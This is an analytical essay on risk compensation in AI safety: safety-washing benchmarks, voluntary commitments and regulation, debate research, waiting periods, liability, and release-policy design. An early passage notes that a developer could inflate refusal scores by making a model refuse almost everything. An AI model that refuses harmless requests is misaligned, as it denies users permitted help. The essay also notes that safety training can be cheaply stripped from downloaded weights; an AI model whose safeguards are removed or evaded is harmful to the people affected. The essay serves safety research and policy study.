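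BBQ is a test of social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then be asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a company could report progress on bias when its model has mostly become better at reasoning.

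Refusal tests were an exception because they measured something distinct from capability. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise its refusal score by making a model refuse almost everything. Customers need the refusal rates for both kinds of request to tell whether a developer has done this.

None of this shows how many companies deliberately mislead people. Safety-washing is easy when safety scores correlate with capability scores, but a company that reports such a safety score may sincerely believe it measures safety.

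### Whether voluntary measures weaken support for laws

Companies can also discourage regulation by restraining themselves. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If the same holds for AI, a joint agreement like the White House accord on superintelligence could reduce demand for AI laws more than one company's safety framework would.

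Six experiments published in 2019 found a similar effect when the milder measure was a government policy. Researchers asked people whether they would support a carbon tax, and sometimes also offered a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. People could support both, but offering the nudge usually reduced support for the tax:

| Group or version of the experiment | Support for the carbon tax without the nudge, or before considering it | Support with the nudge, or after considering it |
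|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Tax described as costly | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as costly, with a nudge about retirement savings instead | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment, no extra information | 70% | 60% |
| Last experiment, people told that the nudge would do little | 70% | 72% |
| Last experiment, people told that the tax could replace other taxes | 70% | 73% |

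The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. They seem to have thought that the energy nudge dealt with part of the same problem as the tax. The effect also appeared among the graduates, who had policy training and about half of whom said they had held a job in which they influenced policy.

The effect disappeared when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Roughly 80 percent still supported the nudge, so disclosing its limits did not noticeably reduce support. The effect also disappeared when the tax seemed less burdensome, which suggests that people overrated the nudge partly because they hoped to avoid an expensive alternative. The size of the effect varied between experiments, and in a few comparisons, including the fall from 70 to 60 percent, it could have been due to chance.

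These experiments measured stated support, and a ten-point fall in support need not make a law ten points less likely to pass. But the size of the drop in a law's chances can determine whether a voluntary AI safety measure is worthwhile. Suppose the measure would remove 5 percent of some risk, and the law would remove another 40 percent of the original risk. If the measure lowers the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 2 percent of the original risk, so the measure is still worthwhile. It does more harm than good only if it lowers that chance by more than 12.5 points. A weak measure that gets a lot of publicity is therefore the most worrying kind.

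### When safety publicity increases support for rules

Voluntary action by companies can also increase support for regulation. In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that announcing a change in corporate practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, could increase support for laws requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. The announcement may draw attention to a problem people had not thought about, or show that companies can afford to fix it.

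This result is compatible with Malhotra and colleagues' findings because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make every company adopt the practice, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a safety framework could increase support for a law requiring all developers to have one, but reduce support for a stricter law that would let the government block dangerous models. Several AI laws built on safety frameworks, which fits the first half of this prediction.

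No equivalent experiment on AI seems to exist, but one could be fairly simple. Researchers would randomly choose which people read about an AI company's safety commitments, then ask everyone about both kinds of law. Another group would also read about the exceptions to those commitments, to see whether this removed any false reassurance. Testing legislators' staff as well as the public would be useful, because staff have more influence on the law and may already know about the exceptions.

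Publicity about danger probably affects people differently from publicity about safeguards. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Guest and colleagues cite a poll in which 70 percent of Americans agreed with it. But the poll can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind, because it had no comparison group of people who had not heard such warnings.

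Warnings about AI may also encourage people to build it. Guest and colleagues point out that arguments about the danger of AI usually imply that it will be very powerful, which could make companies and governments more eager to get it first. They note that concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They think any further effect may be small, because AI's potential power already gets so much attention.

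## Whether the argument would condemn all safety work

Almost every safety measure reassures somebody. A filter might bring a release forward, a passed test might persuade a company to sell a model, and a voluntary promise might weaken support for a law. A critic could therefore object to nearly any measure on the same grounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told another researcher, Joe Collman, in a 2024 online exchange that this was a reason to distrust the whole line of reasoning.

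Collman and Shah were discussing debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides which has the better case. Collman guessed that research on debate did more harm than good, because it might convince sensible developers that a dangerous system was safe. Shah replied that the same argument would imply that most safety work in other fields had been harmful, which is clearly false. People in those fields mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced risk, he said, giving seat belts as an example.

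Studies of drivers and cyclists support Shah on the facts, since riskier behavior probably offsets well under half of the benefit of everyday protective equipment. Collman agreed that safety work in other fields had usually reduced risk, and he denied opposing safety work in general. He argued that researchers should give risk compensation much more weight when choosing what to work on, because AI differs from those fields.

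### Why AI might be different

Collman's main reason was that developers can build AI without understanding it. In most fields, people who have built and worked with a machine for years have a good idea of how it might fail, and managers and regulators are used to relying on them. AI researchers may fix only the dangers they know about. People would then feel much safer while the risk fell only slightly, so Collman's worry is largely about false reassurance.

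Lack of understanding is not unique to AI. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could learn from what happened to their patients. Collman's point that a single AI failure could be unrecoverable is therefore a stronger argument than lack of understanding, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. For misuse that leads to moderate disasters, however, he thought other fields were a much more reasonable guide, and he expected debate research to help.

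He also argued that drivers were the wrong comparison, because he worried less about careless users of AI than about developers and governments. Their equivalents would be car designers and regulators who act differently once seat belts exist. That is a fair criticism of Shah's example. But organisations don't always cancel their safety gains either. New levees speed up housebuilding, yet in the example based on Georgic and Klaiber's estimate, the extra houses cancelled only about 2 percent of the levee's benefit. Credit ratings did far more damage than levees. This mixed record is a reason to examine each measure rather than expect most of them to backfire.

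### Compensation and lost opportunities

Shah thought that part of Collman's worry was about lost opportunities, where a weak safeguard makes people less willing to demand a strong one. He distinguished this from risk compensation, where a safeguard reassures a developer and it releases a stronger model. Collman counted both as compensation, because failing to push for stronger measures is also a risky choice that people make when they feel safe. Shah considered that link very weak. He expected AI capabilities to advance at nearly the same pace even if everyone stopped trying to build safe AI.

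The distinction is useful because a lost opportunity matters only if the stronger measure had a real chance of being adopted. Shah put the chance of a complete ban on research into the most advanced AI below 5 percent, and thought he should probably say below 1 percent. Suppose the chance is 1 percent, a ban would remove all the risk, and debate research would halve the ban's chances. The research is worthwhile if it removes more than about 0.5 percent of the risk that exists without a ban. If the ban had a 20 percent chance, the research would have to remove more than about 11 percent of that risk.

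Collman and Shah disagreed more about how much debate could help without stronger measures than about Shah's estimates, which Collman did not find foolish. Collman thought there was perhaps a 25 percent chance that a low-risk strategy existed that didn't require a huge slowdown, and a much lower chance that people would find and follow it. With 25 years to get things right, he would have supported most practical research, including debate.

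Shah accepted that much technical work would look harmful to someone who thought that, whatever researchers achieved, humanity was doomed without enormous coordination. Much of Collman's case depends on a similar belief, which studies of risk compensation cannot confirm or refute.

### The case of the doomed climber

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne start from a similar belief in *AI Safety*, the source of the rock climber who falls from higher up because somebody gave her chalk. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 and gives the strongest general version of the argument:

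1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. The philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

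The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

They also have an answer to Shah's objection, which is that their argument applies only where a safety measure lets the danger grow. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a front door doesn't help anyone develop more powerful methods of burglary. The argument therefore doesn't condemn most safety work in other fields, but it could still condemn much AI safety work.

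#### Is failure certain?

Optimists, as the philosophers call them, reject the first premise. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because if disasters only become rarer, AI has more time to become powerful before it fails.

Suppose the chance of a failure is 10 percent in the first year. If the annual chance never falls, a failure is over 99 percent likely within 50 years. If it halves every ten years, the chance of ever having a failure is about 87 percent, compared with about 19 percent if it halves every year. The first premise is therefore a prediction that safety will improve slowly.

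The philosophers give three reasons to expect failure. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the added danger will sometimes exceed the added safety for a while. These are good reasons to doubt that risk will halve every year, but they don't make failure certain.

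The risk may also be temporary. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. The model also has the danger end once AI surpasses top human experts, for example because a system that is still under control can help make its successors safe. Gan assumes this without showing it, but the philosophers have not shown that the danger is permanent either.

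Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the three who made the argument, have since written *AI Survival Stories* with Goldstein. It describes four ways humanity could avoid destruction. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity might ban further development, the AI's goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They see serious problems with all four, but they estimate the chance of destruction instead of assuming it. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that they fail to support even their claim that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people.

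A failure that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than one that destroys humanity, so the first premise is easier to believe for smaller disasters. But humanity can survive smaller disasters and learn from them, which weakens the rest of the argument.

#### Are later failures worse?

Another reply is that safeguards can also limit the damage when a failure happens, which is called mitigation. Suppose the harm from a failure equals the system's power, and a safeguard delays the first failure from power 10 to power 15, raising the harm from 10 to 15. If the safeguard also halves the harm from any failure, the harm falls to 7.5, which is less than the original 10 despite the delay. The philosophers accept that this can happen. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

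One objection is that mitigation might make the timing of failures more variable, which could increase expected harm. If harm grows with the square of a system's power when it fails, a failure at power 10 causes 100 units of harm, while an equal chance of failure at power 5 or 15 causes 125 on average. The calculation is right, but a measure that limits damage need not affect timing much. For example, a plan to distribute antiviral drugs after an AI-assisted attack might barely change when the attack comes.

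The harm an AI failure could cause may also reach a maximum. Once an AI system can kill everyone, a later failure might be no worse, and people would have lived longer before it happened. The philosophers acknowledge that their argument would not apply beyond such a maximum, but they doubt there is one, because an AI could do worse things to people than kill them.

#### Is the first failure the one that matters?

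The argument compares only first failures. Critics whom the philosophers call holists think we should also count everything that follows. In the philosophers' example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, but it saves 2,000 lives and is obviously right.

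The philosophers agree but point out that real cases are less certain. Losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. In their example, the attack on the village would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of losing both the town and the city by more than about half a percentage point. This is the strongest argument for allowing an early failure, because even a small chance of preventing a much larger disaster could outweigh the harm the failure causes.

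But the argument works only if an early failure changes what happens next. Suppose that AI fails at every power level from 1 to 6 without safeguards, but only at 3 and 6 with them. If the harm again equals the system's power, safeguards make the first failure three times as bad but cut the total harm from 21 to 9. The philosophers reply that if safety is bad for one climb, it is bad for every later climb too. That does not answer the objection, because there are more falls without safeguards.

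Accidents that do little enough harm to be worth allowing are also unlikely to stop AI development, because developers would probably fix the fault and continue. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on more powerful AI if it is large, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fault that developers could easily fix. They note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

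#### Pausing is a safety measure too

The climber could also come down. Similarly, a pause in AI development is a safety measure that does not in itself help AI become more powerful before it first fails. The conclusion should therefore be limited to opposing safety measures that help development continue to a more dangerous stage. The philosophers themselves suggest that their argument might support banning some AI research or restricting hardware.

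Some research also makes pausing more useful, so not all safety research simply enables greater risk-taking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that evaluations lose much of their value unless developers can hold back when a system becomes too capable to develop or use safely. A pause does more good if researchers use the time well, and in Gan's model safety research continues while capability stays fixed.

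### What happened in aviation

Trammell's idea that safer aeroplanes first increased and later reduced the number of crashes fits the history fairly well. The United States began regulating civil aviation in 1926 at the industry's request. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, the industry's leaders believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential unless the government improved safety standards. They wanted safety partly because it would lead to more flying.

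Historic Croydon Airport, a heritage group, counts 162 deaths from 1930 to 1938 in its figures for what was then London's main airport. That was twice as many as in the previous decade, while the number of passengers rose 25-fold. If those figures cover comparable periods, each passenger's risk fell by about 92 percent even as total deaths doubled. If safety had attracted all the extra passengers, the offset fraction would be about 2.1. Faster and more comfortable planes probably attracted many of them, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can say by how much.

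Worldwide, airliner deaths peaked much later. International Airport Review's *Last year was the safest in the history of commercial aviation* (2018) reports that 1972 was the worst year on record, and that deaths in 2017 were 98 percent lower, at 44. The risk to each passenger fell throughout this period. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* gives these estimates by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra:

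| Period | Chance of dying each time a passenger boards a scheduled flight |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Total deaths fell because safety eventually improved faster than traffic grew. The aviation data firm Cirium found that deaths have dropped by 80 percent since 1990, even though passenger numbers have tripled.

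Total deaths from air travel fell after 1972, and all the journeys people made in the meantime had value. Someone who judged air safety that year only by total deaths would have missed both facts, and might have concluded that decades of work had backfired.

This history is less reassuring about catastrophic AI risks, because investigators could learn from hundreds of crashes, none of which threatened humanity. The three philosophers treat aviation as an exception partly because most people agree that the benefits of mass air travel outweigh occasional crashes. They add that their argument would be stronger if the industry were moving towards aircraft that carried millions of people. If AI safety follows the same path as aviation, accidents may eventually become rarer, but that won't help if an early one is unrecoverable.

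### The cost of accepting the argument wrongly

People have sometimes used the compensation argument against measures that worked. In 1976, the US Congress stopped penalising states that did not require all motorcyclists to wear helmets, and about half the states then repealed or weakened their laws. Opponents of the laws appealed mainly to personal freedom, but some claimed that helmets made riders careless.

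The US road safety agency estimates that a helmet lowers a rider's chance of dying in a crash by 37 percent. To cancel that benefit, riders would have to crash about 1.6 times as often, with equally severe crashes. Nothing in the research on bicycle helmets suggests a response anywhere near that large.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many health authorities advised healthy people not to wear masks. Their main reasons were a shortage of masks for health workers and a lack of evidence that masks would help the public. But the World Health Organization also warned that masks might give people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect distancing and hand washing. It changed its advice in June 2020. Later research found mixed and mostly modest changes in behaviour, and in Aranguren and colleagues' model, the mask's protection outweighed the effect of standing closer. Nobody knows how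 many infections the early advice caused, or how much the worry about false security influenced that advice.

The fear about PrEP did clearer harm, if Rojas Castro and colleagues are right that it held back a very effective way to prevent HIV. The worry about behaviour was reasonable in these cases, but it should not have counted against a measure before anyone had compared the likely change in behaviour with the protection the measure offered.

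Giving up on an AI safeguard could be a similar mistake. The filter described earlier cuts a model's risk from 10 units a month to 1. If the company would have released the model immediately without the filter, the filter prevents 108 units of harm over a year. If the company would have kept the model off the market all year, the filter leads to a release that adds 12 units. The filter therefore lowers expected risk if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the company would have released the model anyway. For a filter that only halves the risk, the chance has to be more than 50 percent.

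### When the argument counts against a particular measure

Anyone who argues that a measure will backfire should identify somebody who is holding back because of the danger and explain how the measure would change their decision. This is the restraint condition from Trammell's model. A critic of the Fable 5 filters could meet this condition, because Anthropic had said it was keeping a similar model from the public until it had better safeguards. The condition is usually harder to meet for a new filter on a model already on general sale, unless the filter helps the company justify something else, such as releasing a stronger model.

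The critic also needs to show that the response is large enough to outweigh the protection. As a rough standard from the filter example, the more risk a safeguard removes, the surer the critic has to be that the developer would otherwise have waited. Someone who objects to a filter that removes 90 percent of the risk has to be more than 90 percent sure of this. Objecting to a weak filter, or to a test that developers greatly overrate, requires much less confidence.

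Aviation shows why an increase in total harm isn't enough by itself to condemn a safety measure. The critic should also count the benefits of the extra activity and say whether people could recover from the worst accidents before safety improved. If the objection is that a weak measure displaces a stronger one, the critic should also estimate the stronger measure's chances of being adopted with and without the weak one.

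The argument shouldn't depend on assuming that AI will fail whatever anyone does, because someone who believes that will object to most technical safety work, however developers respond to it. A useful check is to apply the same reasoning to seat belts. The argument should fail there for a testable reason, such as drivers changing their behavior only slightly, and the critic should have evidence that AI developers respond differently.

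Collman's case against debate research partly meets these conditions. He was thinking of a future in which countries and companies have coordinated well enough to restrain the most reckless developers, and the people deciding whether to go ahead are somewhat overconfident. Debate research could plausibly persuade such people to take a fatal step. The case is much weaker if developers are going ahead without waiting for debate to work. Even in the future he described, the argument doesn't rule out research into how debate might fail, which Collman wanted more of.

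## Designing measures whose safety gains are kept

According to Hedlund, people compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, feel its effect, have a motive to respond and are free to do so. Each of these four conditions suggests a remedy. For example, a regulator can limit what a developer is free to do, and a court can weaken the developer's motive by making it pay for harm. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

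### Limits that don't loosen when safety improves

A safeguard keeps its full safety benefit if the developer can't respond by taking more risk. In Trammell's example with *k* = 1, doubling safety work raises the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if a regulator caps capability at its old level. Without the cap, the same doubling lowers the chance to 0.47. Trammell suggests pushing for policies that improve safety and cap capability together, though the cap reduces the developer's expected payoff from 1.89 to 1.56.

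A cap has to limit something other than measured risk, or it will allow more activity as safeguards improve, just as a value-at-risk limit lets a bank hold more bonds when prices are calm. The borrowing limit on American banks did not depend on how safe their assets looked. It sometimes stopped banks from using the full allowance that AAA ratings gave them, though it did not keep Citigroup out of CDOs. For AI, a limit on the number of users or on computing power for research would work like the borrowing limit, whereas a limit on estimated harm would have the same weakness as value-at-risk.

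A town can likewise restrict building behind a new levee. Ding and colleagues suspect that such laws have worked in the United States, but they did not measure the effect.

Guest and colleagues recommend licences. These work best when the regulator can attach conditions. California's regulator, for example, allowed Waymo's cars on city streets but not on freeways.

Guest and colleagues would also limit how many companies can release a dangerous system, since one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster. Governments could restrict access to very large computing clusters, and developers could guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing could concentrate power in a few hands.

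### Amodei's waiting period

The best-known proposal for a fixed delay is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for laws on the most advanced AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

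This design resists offsetting because a better safeguard would not shorten the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. If they do, safety research gets a short head start. The exemption may be hard to enforce because research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too.

Critics who want a slower pace mostly think the wait is too short. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much it would delay several milestones:

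| Estimate by | Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They compare their result with Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. At that rate, a full year of delay would require a wait of roughly 174 days. It would probably require more, because a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day, which suggests that longer waits bring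 diminishing returns.

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. If a law covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could train a series of slightly better models and perhaps never have to wait.

Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

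They also disagree about Amodei's fifth principle, which would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. One reason to agree with Lifland is that the threshold rule can allow more capable models each time safety improves, and the added risk could cancel the whole safety gain. A fixed cap would not allow more computing power in return for better safety.

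Other critics distrust the source of the plan. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it regulatory capture, meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These are good reasons for an agency to set the length of the wait, but weaker reasons to reject the wait altogether, because having to wait before using the most capable new models would probably hurt the leading company most.

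It is unclear how much support the plan has. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic, but a company can want strict limits without supporting this plan.

No field offers a good test of such a wait, and Anthropic has only just adopted its own. The nearest evidence is the company's delay in training its next model. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay had helped the company move people into security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of these its staff would have fixed anyway. The delay probably did little to slow AI progress, because other research continued. In Lifland's model, it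 slowed progress by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### Keeping beliefs accurate

When a developer publishes a single reassuring number, readers can easily forget how uncertain it is. In the earlier example, a model that passed a test still had a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous, because the test caught only 60 percent of dangerous models. If the testers know only that it catches between 40 and 80 percent, that chance is between 5 and 14 percent. A company willing to accept 10 percent could release the model if it used the central estimate of 9.5 percent but not if it used the upper estimate of 14 percent, so the decision depends on which figure its policy requires.

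A useful report would state the whole range, which dangers the test left out, and whether the result would hold for a more capable model. The best evidence that such statements help comes from the carbon tax experiments, in which a weak policy stopped reducing support for the tax once people learned how little the policy would do. A warning alone may help less, judging by the banners that warned about a flattering chatbot.

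Outside evaluators can correct a company that overrates its safeguards if they have their own evidence. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments commission experts to assess developers' safety claims and publish the results. They add that these experts should be willing to praise good work, even by a company they otherwise criticise, so that developers benefit from doing it. Amodei wants the law to require each company to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

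Parekh compares this arrangement to bank supervision, which is a mixed precedent. American banks had supervisors before 2008 and still bought large amounts of inaccurately rated CDOs. METR's review of Anthropic is more encouraging because it found an important omission from the company's public summary. Neither case shows whether evaluators change what a company releases.

Disclosure also needs to go with a limit or a change in incentives, because accurate beliefs don't prevent deliberate risk compensation.

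### Making developers bear the risk

Liability gives a developer a reason to care about harm to other people. In the dangerous valley example, the developer valued life without its system at 1 and society valued it at 10. If courts could make the developer pay the difference of 9 after a catastrophe, its best choice would change from *C* = *S* − 1 to *C* = *S* − 10. It would release nothing until *S* passed 10, which is also when a weak system starts to benefit society, so the valley would disappear. If it had to pay only half the difference, it would start releasing systems at *S* = 5.5, and part of the valley would remain.

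Even full liability doesn't stop the developer from turning safety gains into capability. Once *S* passes 10, more safety work leads to a stronger system and a lower chance of survival. But under full liability, the developer makes this trade only when it is worth it to everyone who bears the risk.

Mortgage lenders seem to have checked borrowers less as they sold more of their loans, which is some evidence that bearing the loss makes companies more careful. Making AI developers bear the losses they cause would be difficult, because no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the company or everyone else, and smaller harms may be hard to trace to one developer.

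Amodei argues that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that following those laws should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone isn't enough. This matters for offsetting because a company that could escape lawsuits by passing a test would have a strong reason to pass it but little reason to look for dangers the test missed.

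Guest and colleagues mention a windfall clause as another way to bring a developer's interests closer to society's. The developer would agree to share profits above some very high level, so it would gain less from a risky release that succeeded. The clause is still a proposal, and the threshold might be so high that it rarely affected a decision.

Insurance can strengthen or remove a developer's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $1 billion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of one from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard is worth $10 million a year to an uninsured developer, but nothing to one with full insurance at a fixed price. This loss of incentive is called moral hazard. If the developer must pay the first $200 million itself, the safeguard is worth $2 million a year. If the insurer also lowers its price to match the lower risk, the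 safeguard is worth $10 million a year again.

That last step requires an insurer that can measure the risk. AIG misjudged the mortgage securities it was exposed to, even though it had far more data on defaults than anyone has on AI catastrophes. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, better than it suits the worst ones.

Developers also need a risk limit that doesn't depend on what their rivals do. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 10 percent to the existing risk, and each reasons that the others have already created most of it. Total risk rises to 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its original level. The competitor clauses in current safety frameworks could allow this, but an absolute limit on total risk would prevent it.

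But an absolute limit is also a fixed risk tolerance, so it leaves developers free to offset a safeguard's entire gain by taking more risk. One solution is to lower the limit as safeguards improve. If a new safeguard halves the risk and the regulator lowers the limit by a quarter, the developer can offset only half of the gain (an offset fraction of 0.5). Aviation suggests that an industry can keep getting safer in this way for decades, since the risk of dying on a flight fell about 39-fold between the 1970s and the early 2020s. The figures don't show how much of this came from stricter standards and how much from better technology.

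### Choosing work that is hard to offset

Researchers and their funders can often choose which systems to make safer. Trammell advises them to favour the moderately capable system that a developer will deploy anyway, and to avoid also making it much safer to deploy a stronger system that the developer is holding back out of fear. Pinter similarly favours using levees near Sacramento to protect the existing downtown over using them to open empty floodplain to development.

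Trammell illustrates the danger with a thought experiment about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, presumably because its risks put most people off. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people than alcohol does. This is why a product that people avoid because of its dangers is a bad candidate for safety work if the only aim is fewer deaths.

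There are also good reasons to ignore this advice, and Trammell points out that there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, if developers already do a lot of safety work on models they are about to release, work by outsiders may replace some of it. Work on more distant systems is less likely to crowd out anyone else's. A company under pressure from rivals may also release the stronger system whether or not anyone has made it safer.

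In Trammell's model, how much of a safety gain is kept also depends on *k*, the value that decision-makers place on life without the system. When safety work makes capability cheaper, people with a low *k* offset less of the gain, because they were never very cautious. If Americans have more to lose than Chinese people because they are richer, and the two countries build different kinds of AI, then this sort of safety work would do more good on Chinese AI. Trammell notes that the comparison could go the other way. Nobody can measure *k* for a company or a country, so it is a poor basis for choosing projects.

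Trammell also recommends measures that people can offset only after a long delay. A developer can respond to a new filter within weeks by releasing a model. Guest and colleagues suggest using AI to repair security flaws in the wider world's software before attackers exploit them, and developers would take longer to respond to that. A developer might eventually loosen its hacking filters because so many flaws were gone, but it couldn't sensibly do so until users had installed the repairs. Evidence from cars offers some support, since stability control, which drivers seldom notice, has kept much more of its benefit than anti-lock brakes. No one has made a similar comparison for AI.

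#### Should safety work look less effective than it is?

Trammell's last suggestion is to prefer work whose effect on risk people underestimate. This makes sense, because a developer that underrates a safeguard will do less to offset it. In the extreme case, researchers would make a system safer in secret, but Trammell doubts this is usually possible, since the developer has to know about an improvement to use it.

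Researchers can honestly choose a project that others happen to underrate, but deliberately understating its results would be dishonest and would probably backfire. A developer that believed the understatement might not install the safeguard, and a funder might stop paying for it. Once people discovered the deception, they would also have reason to doubt researchers who reported that a system was dangerous. Researchers who understated their results would find it hard to condemn safety-washing, which misleads people by overstating safety.

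A developer can get much of the same benefit openly by leaving a margin for error. Suppose testers estimate that a filter stops 90 percent of harmful requests, with a range from 80 to 95 percent, and they publish all three figures. If the developer planned on 90 percent, offering the model to ten times as many people would return harm to its old level. If its policy requires it to plan on 80 percent, it can offer the model to only five times as many. If the 90 percent estimate is right, harm then falls to half its old level, and the offset fraction is 0.44 instead of 1. The drawback is that about half of the possible new users must wait until better tests narrow the range.

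### Keeping the ability to withdraw a model

Some mistakes will get past every precaution, so a developer also needs to be able to undo a release. Guest and colleagues recommend offering powerful models through a service that the developer controls, such as a website, rather than letting people download the weights. The developer can then add a filter, remove a feature or shut off access. The developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Guest and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that someone with a language model's weights could largely remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

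Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Waymo's pauses of its freeway rides show that companies can withdraw AI products quickly.

A developer may release a model sooner, despite doubts about its safety, if it thinks it can withdraw the model later. That is reasonable when harm builds up slowly and somebody is watching for it, but withdrawal comes too late if the model has already helped an attacker start a pandemic. Withdrawal also becomes harder as more people depend on a model. For example, a hospital that has built one into its records system might lobby to keep it running. Developers should therefore make sure that important customers can switch to an older model, and should practise the switch.

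### Rewriting a release clause

Most of these ideas can go into a company's release policy. Suppose the policy contains this clause:

> The company will deploy the model once safeguard X passes its test.

The clause makes one test result sufficient for release. It doesn't limit how many people can then use the model, or say what happens if X later turns out to be weak. A version that is harder to offset might read:

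> The company will not release the model to the public until an outside evaluator finds that safeguard X stops at least 90 percent of harmful requests, using the low end of the evaluator's range. Passing this test neither requires the company to release the model nor is enough to justify releasing it. If the company decides to release it after weighing all the evidence, it will admit no more than a tenth of the planned number of users for the first 60 days, and no more than the planned number after that. It will publish the planned number before anyone tests X. It will withdraw the model if later checks find that X stops less than 80 percent of harmful requests. It will not use the evaluator's result to justify releasing a stronger model.

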